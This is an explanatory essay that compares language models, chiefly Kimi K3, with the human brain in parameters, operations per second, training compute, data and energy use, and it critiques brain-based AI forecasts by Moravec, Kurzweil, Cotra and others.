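Still, a falling requirement makes it hard to use a brain figure as a fixed threshold for AI. Suppose the brain performs exactly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the first machine that can do all the brain's tasks needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and better software then cuts this to a third every year, the requirement will take a little over six years to fall to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and machines will have been doing the tasks throughout. If the first such machine needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, computers will have been fast enough for years before anyone wrote the software. In both cases, knowing the brain's figure wouldn't tell us when the first machine would arrive.

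## How do language models compare with the brain in parameters and operations?

A large language model has far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. It also needs fewer operations per second to write one reply than the 10¹⁵ people often quote for a brain. But training it can take more operations than a brain performs in decades. These comparisons depend on which features of the model we match with which features of the brain.

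Most of the examples below use Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Anyone can download it, so its design is public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token.

### Parameters and synapses

Nearly all of K3's parameters are weights. The model multiplies signals by these weights, much as a synapse scales the effect of a spike, so people often compare the number of parameters with the number of synapses. A brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as K3 has parameters.

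One synapse doesn't necessarily correspond to one parameter, though. K3 stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues give as a minimum for the strength of a synapse. But a simulation might need several numbers per synapse, because a synapse also has a probability of releasing transmitter, a supply of vesicles that runs down with use, and chemistry that controls how it learns. Steven Byrnes, however, thinks the brain may need about ten neighbouring synapses to make one working connection, in which case ten synapses would correspond to one parameter.

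A model can also use the same parameter in many places, as K3 does when it applies the same weights to every token in a text. A synapse connects only two particular neurons, so a brain may have to learn the same thing many times, as Byrnes suggests it does for detecting edges.

We could instead compare how much language models and brains can store. Morris and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained small GPT-style models on random data until they could memorise no more, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for storing made-up facts. The result depends heavily on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter when its models memorised random labels.

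At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, K3 could hold 0.7 to 1.3 terabytes. That is 1% to 2% of what 10¹⁴ synapses could hold at 4.7 bits each, but 70 to 130 times the 10 gigabytes of useful information that Byrnes thinks an adult brain stores.

Geoffrey Hinton argues that backpropagation may be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses, because language models contain far more knowledge than any one person despite having perhaps a hundredth as many connections. The claim that they contain more knowledge is hard to deny if knowledge means facts that people have written down. It is less clear for knowledge such as how to catch a ball or find the way home, which nobody knows how to measure in the same units.

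Even for written facts, the brain may know less than a model for reasons other than its learning method. A person lives for two or three billion seconds, so a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has tens of thousands of them for every second of experience. A person could have plenty of room left for facts and know less because they never encountered most of them. Models also need fewer connections because they use the same weights at every position in the text, which would help them under any learning method.

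### Total and active parameters

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. Two more experts in each of these layers process every token. So only 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the total, are active for each token. The proportion is similar in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

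The total parameter count is the better number to compare with synapses for storage, because the machine has to keep all the experts in memory when the next token may use different ones. The active parameter count determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

The brain is sparse too, but the share of its synapses that are active depends on the time window. A person takes about 0.3 seconds to say one token. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, between 3% and roughly 26% of synapses would receive a spike in that time. In one millisecond, at most 0.1% would.

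### What one token costs

A model multiplies each active weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about two FLOPs per active parameter:

2 × 104 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token.

The rule leaves out attention, which lets the model use earlier parts of the text. For each new token, a unit called an attention head scores every earlier token by multiplying a list of numbers from the new token by a list from the earlier one, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It then adds up a second list from each earlier token, weighted by the scores. The number of operations per new token grows with the length of the text.

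SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives the numbers we need to work this out. K3 uses full attention in 24 of its 93 layers, with 96 heads in each. The first list has 192 entries and the second has 128, and each entry takes a multiplication and an addition:

24 layers × 96 heads × (192 + 128) entries × 2 FLOPs ≈ 1.5 million FLOPs for each earlier token.

The other 69 layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every token, which adds less than 1% to the cost of the weights. Attention therefore costs as much as the weights once the text reaches about 140,000 tokens. (K3 stores earlier tokens in a compressed form. A program that works directly on the compressed version performs about three times as many FLOPs for attention, but needs less memory.)

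Attention took a larger share of the computation in K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, which used full attention throughout. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that Moonshot gave K2 only 64 heads per layer because 128 would have increased its inference FLOPs by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. Since doubling the heads would add 83%, the original 64 must already have accounted for about 83% of the FLOPs at that length.

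### From tokens to FLOP/s

People speak at around 150 words a minute, or about 3.3 tokens a second. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives K3's output speed as 62 tokens a second. Multiplying by the cost per token gives these rates for a single reply:

| Length of the text so far | FLOPs per token | FLOP/s at speaking pace | FLOP/s at 62 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
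| 100,000 tokens | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1.7 × 10¹² | 5.6 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |

With a short text, K3 needs about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at speaking pace, which is 1/1,400 of 10¹⁵, and about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at its usual speed, which is 1/77 of 10¹⁵. The rate at its usual speed is slightly above 10¹³, the low end of the usual brain estimate.

Speaking pace may be the wrong speed to match, because people think about more than they say. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* cites a forecast that puts a person's speed at about 13 tokens a second. K3 would need 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s to run at that speed, but nobody knows how to measure human thought in tokens.

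These rates also don't measure the total computation an answer takes. K3 always reasons in writing before it replies. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 30-token answer, the rate stays near 10¹³ FLOP/s, but the total is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, some 700 times what the answer alone would take. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform as many in 4.5 seconds. To compare a model with a person on a task, we have to multiply each one's rate by the time it takes.

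Running several copies at once also raises the rate. Seventy-seven copies of K3 working on parts of the same problem together use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a thousand use 1.3 × 10¹⁶. We could call the thousand copies one system that uses more compute than a brain, or a thousand systems that each use less. Which description we choose depends on whether a single copy could have done the job.

Serving many users, by contrast, can make a model seem to need more compute than it does. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more AI chips, partly because the model is so large. Sixty-four Rubin GPUs have a combined rating of 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and one reply at 62 tokens a second uses 0.005% of that. The operator keeps the machine busy by processing many people's requests together. Using the machine's rating as an estimate of the compute K3 needs for one conversation would therefore be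 too high by a factor of 20,000.

### A lifetime of learning

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ in total. People often compare this total with the compute used to train a model.

Training takes about three times as many FLOPs per token as running the model. The model first makes a prediction, at two FLOPs per active parameter. Backpropagation then takes two more to work out how each weight should change and another two to pass the error back to the previous layer. So, leaving out attention,

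training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model from Abu Dhabi (unrelated to Kimi K2) that has about 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens before its final fine-tuning. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The table applies the formula to both models and to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, all active, and about 300 billion training tokens.

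| Model | Training FLOPs | Lifetimes of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| K2-Horizon's largest model (2026) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 100 |

The last row comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the word "most" means the largest Claude models could have used more.

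The number of lifetimes is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's operations per second. At 10¹³ operations per second, a lifetime is 10²² operations, and training even GPT-3 took 30 lifetimes. At 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime is 10²⁶ operations, and training any model in the table took less than one lifetime.

The two totals also include different things. The brain's 10²⁴ operations cover everything it did in those years, including walking, reading the news and learning. The model's total covers only the final training run, and leaves out earlier experiments and sometimes the work of producing the data. About 10 trillion of the tokens available for training the K2-Horizon models were synthetic, meaning other models had written or rewritten them. A model with 30 billion active parameters would use 6 × 10²³ FLOPs to write 10 trillion tokens, a quarter of the training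 run's total.

### Words heard and words read

Estimates of how many words English-speaking children hear range from a few million to about ten million per year. At the high end, a person hears 200 million words, or about 270 million tokens, by age 20. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 60,000 times as many tokens. Hearing them all at speaking pace would take about 160,000 years nonstop.

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. At an estimated 20 megabits a second from the retina, a person awake for 16 hours a day receives 8 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes in 20 years. K2-Horizon's 17 trillion tokens amount to 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, since it takes 18 bits to identify one of about 250,000 possible tokens. By this measure, the person receives 27 times as much data as the model.

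Most of those visual bits are repetitive, though, and people born blind learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words. Children can also act, ask questions and see what happens, while a model in its first stage of training mostly processes whatever text comes next.

Jacob Cannell has suggested that the brain needs less data because it has so many synapses. In artificial networks, a larger model usually learns more from each example but uses more compute on it. Synapses take fairly few of an animal's resources, but experience takes time, so a large network that learns from few examples suits it well. AI developers have plenty of text and limited memory on each chip, so they tend to train smaller networks on more data. If Cannell is right, the 60,000-fold difference in words partly reflects a choice about how to use compute, and doesn't directly measure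 how much better the brain learns. Byrnes thinks the brain's advantage comes mostly from other differences in how it learns.

### Should evolution count as training?

A newborn's brain already has its main regions, its learning rules and some of its wiring. Evolution produced these, and Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed around 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. If we count evolution as the brain's training, no training run has used close to that much computation.

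But Cotra's count of the genome's parameters suggests that the genome is too small to store much of what an adult knows. Evolution passed on something more like a model's architecture and training method than its trained weights. AI researchers designed the architecture and training method, and nobody includes their work in the FLOPs of a training run.

So a single lifetime is the fairer match for a single training run. Evolution matters if we want to know how much computation it would take to find a design by blind search. Even then, 10⁴¹ would only be the amount one search used, and researchers should need far less because they can copy each other's ideas and test a change within days.

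Models also inherit knowledge through their training text, which records the discoveries of billions of people. A model that learns calculus from it doesn't have to repeat Newton's work. Children benefit from the same discoveries at school, but they read much less about them.

### GPT-3 and the brain's language areas

A fairer comparison would match a model with the part of the brain that does a similar job. Byrnes and Cannell tried this with GPT-3, which is now long out of date. Byrnes guessed that the areas for language and related concepts make up a tenth of the cortex, and that one thought takes about 0.3 seconds. With 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain,

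10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.1 × 0.3 seconds = 3 × 10¹² FLOPs per thought.

He compared this with one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, which together make a prediction and calculate how to change the weights. He estimated that the two passes take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs and concluded that GPT-3 did about ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the brain.

Cannell estimated that GPT-3's two passes take 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. He also thought the whole brain might need only 10¹³ FLOP/s, which would lower the computation for a thought to 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. He concluded that GPT-3 and the brain's language areas use roughly the same amount of computation, within the uncertainty. At six FLOPs per parameter, the two passes take about 10¹² FLOPs, which is a third of the brain's figure on Byrnes's assumptions and about three times Cannell's lower figure.

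Cannell estimated that the brain's language areas perform 10²¹ to 10²² operations in a billion seconds (about 32 years) of learning. Training GPT-3 took 30 to 300 times as many operations, on nearly a thousand times as much language as a person encounters in that time.

Cannell cited studies in which the internal activity of language models predicted recordings from people's language areas, and took this as evidence that the two compute much the same thing. Byrnes replied that networks with different designs can have similar features. Suppose the visual cortex reuses its edge detectors, as some artificial networks do, but scientists have only invented networks that don't. The scientists would find similar features in similar layers and might wrongly conclude that the brain uses their design. Even if the activity matches, GPT-3 was much worse than a person at many things people do with language.

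Such a comparison quickly goes out of date as new models appear. K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and can do far more, but it uses only 60% as many FLOPs per token because so few of its parameters are active for each token.

### What machines can do at a known cost

When a model does a job as well as an expert, the number of FLOPs it uses is an upper limit on the compute the job requires. Whoever runs the model can count those FLOPs without estimating the brain's compute.

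There are now many such jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models handle software tasks that take a skilled person 8 to 12 hours, and that open models reach the same level about four months later. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. *My picture of the present in AI* describes an older version of this test as mostly saturated, and the evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure. AI models have also solved major open problems. For example, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

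Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that K3 designed a small chip for running language models and verified it in simulation, in 48 hours and without human help. Neurohive says a team of engineers would normally need months. If one copy of K3 wrote continuously at 62 tokens a second, it produced about 11 million tokens. Producing them took 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs if the text it had to look back on stayed short, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ if that text was a million tokens long throughout.

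If an engineer's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 6 × 10²⁰ in a month of 160 working hours. That is at least 30 times K3's total, and the team would have had several engineers. At 10¹³ operations a second, the month's total is 6 × 10¹⁸, which is within K3's range. K3's actual total could be lower if it spent much of the time waiting for design software, or higher if several copies worked in parallel or read a lot of material. Neither K3's total nor the engineer's includes the computation done by the design software, which both use.

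K3's abilities are too uneven for us to conclude that it matches a brain on a thirtieth of the compute. Moonshot reports 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 23.4% on CritPt, which tests research-level physics. K3 scores 88.3% on command-line work and 33.4% on a test of customer service for a bank.

A model with a low score might need more FLOP/s, different training data or a better algorithm, and we can't tell which from the score. Only the first would raise the compute required. A low score also doesn't always mean that a model is worse than people, since most people would do badly on CritPt. To say that a machine matches the whole brain, we'd need a list of tasks and a standard for each, and nobody has agreed on either. The chip design shows how much compute was enough to design that chip, but not how much would be enough for the tasks K3 still fails.

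Learning on the job is one of the hardest abilities to put on such a list. K3's weights don't change while it works, so it can keep what it learns only in its text, whereas an engineer's synapses keep changing. If K3 updated its weights after every token, it would need 3.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at its usual speed by the six-FLOP rule, which is 26 times less than 10¹⁵. Even with those updates, it might not learn as much from a week at work as a person does.

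## Which mistakes are common when brain figures are put to use?

The most common mistake is to use a figure for one quantity as if it were a figure for another. For example, people use a peak rate where they need an average, or treat an estimate of what a machine needs as a measurement of what a brain does. The mistake is easy to miss because the arithmetic is usually right, but the result can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

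### Peak rates and average rates

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate how many FLOP/s a human brain can perform. They treat the input at each synapse as one number, so a neuron that adds up 1,000 to 10,000 inputs performs about that many FLOPs for each spike it fires. Then they multiply:

- Low end: 86 billion neurons × 1,000 FLOPs per spike × 1,000 spikes per second = 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
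- High end: 86 billion neurons × 10,000 FLOPs per spike × 2,000 spikes per second = 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The firing rates come from the refractory period, the short time after a spike when a neuron can't fire again, so they are the maximum possible rates. The calculation applies them to every neuron at once. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within the usual range.

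Ma and Guo call their result a maximum, but they compare it with the 20 watts that a brain uses on average and conclude that the brain is at least ten million times as efficient as a silicon chip. According to Lennie's energy calculation, a brain couldn't run anywhere near that maximum on 20 watts. If we assume one spike per second per neuron, the brain performs roughly 20 to 200 times as many FLOPs per joule as an RTX 4090 does at its rated speed.

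Ma and Guo's highest figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, depends on how much information the brain can store, which they calculate by assuming that the timing of neural activity matters down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. The timing of a spike within a 20-millisecond window can then carry 138 bits, compared with 4.3 bits if timing matters only to the nearest millisecond. Ma and Guo think the estimate is reasonable because the minimum power it requires under Landauer's principle is 2.37 watts, a little less than the 3 watts they allow for computing and communication. But any lower estimate would also fit within 3 watts, so this doesn't support theirs in particular.

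### Clock rates and thinking speed

To compare how fast machines and people think, we need to know how long each takes to do the same job. People sometimes conclude that machines think millions of times faster than we do because a processor's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while a typical neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second at most. These two rates only measure how often a small part can change its state.

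Comparing a chip's clock rate with the speed of neurons exaggerates how much faster a model runs than a brain. Kimi K3 takes 16 milliseconds to write a token, or 16 million ticks of a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Its 93 layers have to run in order, so it completes about 5,800 layers a second. If neurons take five milliseconds per step, a brain completes 200 steps a second. K3 is then about 29 times faster in sequential steps, while the clock rate would suggest five million times. K3 writes about 19 times as fast as people speak.

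Even these ratios don't measure thinking speed, because one step can do much more than another. A small language model usually writes faster than a large one, but it may never solve a problem that the large one can. A better measure is how long a machine and a person each take on a job that both can do, since their speeds can't be compared on a job that only one can finish. K3 reportedly designed a chip in 48 hours. If engineers would have needed two months, K3 was 30 times faster at that job.

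### Twenty watts

In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sachin Sharma writes that a 20-watt cortex outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware at the same kind of pattern recognition. Sharma calculated this rather than testing it, by dividing an assumed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain by 20 watts and comparing the answer with 10¹² FLOPs per joule for current hardware. Those inputs actually give 1,000 to 100,000 watts. If we instead assume 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain, the hardware is already twice as efficient. A sound comparison would measure the energy each uses on the same task instead of guessing how many operations the brain performs.

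Comparing a brain with a data centre adds another problem, because a brain serves one person and a data centre serves many. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips. At about 2 kilowatts each, 64 Rubin GPUs use 128 kilowatts, or 6,400 times as much as a brain. But suppose they write a thousand replies at once, which would take about 5% of their rated speed. Each reply then uses 128 watts, and at 62 tokens a second that is about 2 joules per token. A person speaking 3.3 tokens a second on 20 watts uses 6 joules per token. So the same machine can look thousands of times worse than a brain or three times better. (The thousand replies are an assumption, the sum leaves out cooling, and a brain does much else while its owner is talking.)

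Training uses far more energy, but a model is trained only once for all its copies. At 10¹² FLOPs per joule, the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs used to train Kimi K2 would take 3 × 10¹² joules, as much as 150 brains use in 32 years. If a million people use the model, each person's share is the energy one brain uses in 42 hours.

### Dating AI by its hardware

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when human-level AI would arrive by extending the trend in computer speed to the year it would reach their estimate of the brain's speed. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) gives their figures. In 1988, Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed and strong AI to arrive around 2010. In 2001, Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

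The method seems robust because computers improved exponentially. If their speed doubles every year, a brain figure that is ten times too low makes the date only 3.3 years too early, and a thousandfold error shifts it by ten years.

Moravec was nearly right about the hardware. A supercomputer reached 10¹³ operations a second in 2008, according to Yudkowsky, but human-level AI didn't follow. Kurzweil's hardware date was too early, at least for 16-bit arithmetic. In 2023, an H100 chip performed about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $40,000, so $1,000 bought roughly 1/800 of the computing power he had predicted.

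Both forecasts should have been based on the compute that the first human-level AI would use, given what its builders knew at the time. Moravec instead used an estimate of how much would be enough with good software, and Kurzweil used a count of the brain's own activity. Yudkowsky points out that the compute needed falls as people learn more about building AI, while the compute available rises. The date depends on when the two meet, but the charts showed only the compute available.

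### From a brain figure to a training cost

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy deals with part of this problem by estimating the compute needed to *train* an AI. *Forecasting transformative AI* explains the question behind the method: how much would it cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when will somebody be able to afford it? Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considers six ways to estimate the training compute. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Cotra gives the most weight to a family of estimates that work like this:

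1. Start with about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain, and multiply by ten because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated. The model then needs 10¹⁶ FLOPs for each "subjective second", the work a person would do in a second.
2. Divide by about 30 to get the number of parameters, based on the ratio in existing networks. This gives 3 × 10¹⁴, a little below the number of synapses that Cotra assumes.
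3. Estimate the training data from the number of parameters, using the way data needs have grown with model size in machine learning.

The formula is

training FLOPs = F × H × KPᵅ,

where F is the FLOPs per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds pass before the model can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It could be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on its value, the median estimate is between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOPs.

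Only F comes directly from the brain. Dividing the totals by 10¹⁶ gives the model 10¹⁵ to 10²² subjective seconds of training, or at least 30 million years, while a 32-year-old has lived for 10⁹ seconds. The rest of the estimate therefore depends on how much data artificial networks need, which has little to do with how fast a brain computes.

In *Biological Anchors*, Cotra combined these estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

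### Yudkowsky's objection

In a dialogue with invented lines for Moravec and Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky argued that all these forecasts fail because brains and machines use computation too differently for one to tell us how much the other needs. A brain uses about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction is obviously absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. We know much less about how each uses computation, so the same mistake is harder to see in forecasts based on computation.

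He also expected a good design to need fewer operations than a brain. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel processors, but they can't always imitate it. Precise parts can also imitate noisy ones more easily than the reverse. He said the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, but that figure is about energy and doesn't show how many operations are wasted. He added that evolution has had much less time to improve general intelligence than to improve neurons.

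The comparison with watts goes a little too far. By 2020, researchers had good evidence that models improve in a fairly regular way as training compute increases, and there is no such relationship with watts. But this evidence is about artificial networks, so although it supports using FLOPs to forecast AI, it doesn't show that a brain figure is the right place to start.

Defenders of Cotra's method reply that it gives a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive, because once somebody can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, AI will probably arrive by that route or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes the brute-force route works. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Language models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, but developers also changed their design and training, so this was not a clean test of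 his prediction.

Astral Codex Ten concluded in February 2026 that the forecast's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which had nothing to do with brains. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one paper about image classifiers, but the actual increase was about 200%. Together with more spending and longer training runs, this made effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

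The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. The article puts the gap between 2020's models and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster. A tenfold error in the brain figure moves it somewhat more, because a larger model also needs more data. Still, the date is a poor test of the brain figure, since very different figures would have given similar dates.

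Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. Yudkowsky was probably right, though, that AI would arrive sooner than the 2050s. His objection to the anchors is harder to judge. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ FLOPs. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that is equivalent to at most 7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs with 2020's algorithms, less than 1% of Cotra's lowest median. If they became six times as efficient each year, as another estimate suggests, the limit would be nearly half that median. We can't tell whether today's models are far below the brain-based requirement or close to it until we know how fast algorithms improve.

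The tenfold allowance for less sophisticated designs has a similar weakness. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the objection about kidneys and leaves, David Schneider-Joseph adds that the same comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later. A forecast for 2020, however, needed an allowance that changes as algorithms improve.

### Carlsmith's figures in other people's models

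People often change the meaning of Carlsmith's estimates when they use them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that his methods converge on 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s "of computation occurring in the human brain". But Carlsmith was estimating what a machine would need, not what occurs in a brain. His range for modelling the brain's signalling also starts lower, at 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, raises one of Carlsmith's figures. It measures AI labour in "digital workers":

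digital workers on a task = compute used to run AI on that task / compute needed to do one person's work on it.

Epoch AI based the requirement for the easiest tasks on a real character-recognition program, and got about 10¹⁵ FLOPs a year. There is no program to measure for the hardest tasks, so it used the brain. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain comes to 3 × 10²² FLOPs a year. Epoch AI raised this by one to two orders of magnitude, to 10²⁴, because the brain is "known to be highly efficient".

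That reason doesn't justify the increase. If the brain is energy-efficient, a machine may need more watts to match it, but not more operations. If the brain gets more done with each operation, a machine might well need more operations than the brain performs. But Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ was already an estimate of what a machine would need, so it doesn't have to be converted from a count of the brain's operations.

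A better reason for some increase is that Carlsmith assumed the right software, while *GATE* counts compute in units based on the software of 2025. A model of what people will run should allow for worse software, but the size of that allowance should come from evidence about software, not from the brain's reputation for efficiency. Cotra allowed a factor of ten for a similar shortfall, compared with about 30 here.

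The increase greatly reduces the number of digital workers. *GATE* starts with 10²⁸ FLOPs a year for running AI. If models could already do the hardest tasks, that would support 10,000 digital workers at the raised figure and about 330,000 at Carlsmith's. Both numbers are within Epoch AI's range, which allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction.

### Counting minds in brain-equivalents

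In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller makes two estimates of how many digital minds there might be. One uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a benchmark for a human-level mind. The other starts from demand, such as how many people will want a virtual friend or an AI secretary. Together they suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s.

Shiller defines a digital mind by traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, not by its operations. Dividing the world's compute by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore gives the number of minds that computers could support if each needs that much, not the number that exist. The result also depends heavily on how much compute each mind is assumed to need. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, all the AI hardware in the world could perform at most 10²² FLOP/s in 2023. That would support ten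 million minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a billion at 10¹³, or 100,000 at 10¹⁷.

We can't count minds by measuring compute. Shiller notes that one model on one group of chips might act as a hundred different virtual friends. The number of FLOPs is the same whether we treat these as one mind or a hundred.

Sharma's "brain-equivalents" avoid some of these problems, because the unit is only a name for 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A data centre with ten times as many brain-equivalents as another has ten times the computing capacity, whatever the true figure for a brain. Problems arise when the unit is converted back into people, because the result then depends on the figure chosen for a brain. Sharma warns that brain-equivalents aren't minds, but then describes a data centre of a few hundred megawatts as having a small city's worth of human cortex in raw FLOP/s. At 300 megawatts and 10¹² FLOPs per joule, the data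 centre has 30,000 brain-equivalents. If the unit were based on Carlsmith's lowest figure for the brain's signalling, the same data centre would have 30 million, more than the population of almost any city in the world.

Sharma also imagines a civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts, 1% of it for computing. Its 10¹⁰ brain-equivalents would amount to "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant". The same computers could generate nearly a thousand K3 replies at once for each inhabitant. We'd need to know what one mind requires to say how many minds those computers amount to, and choosing 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as a unit doesn't establish that.
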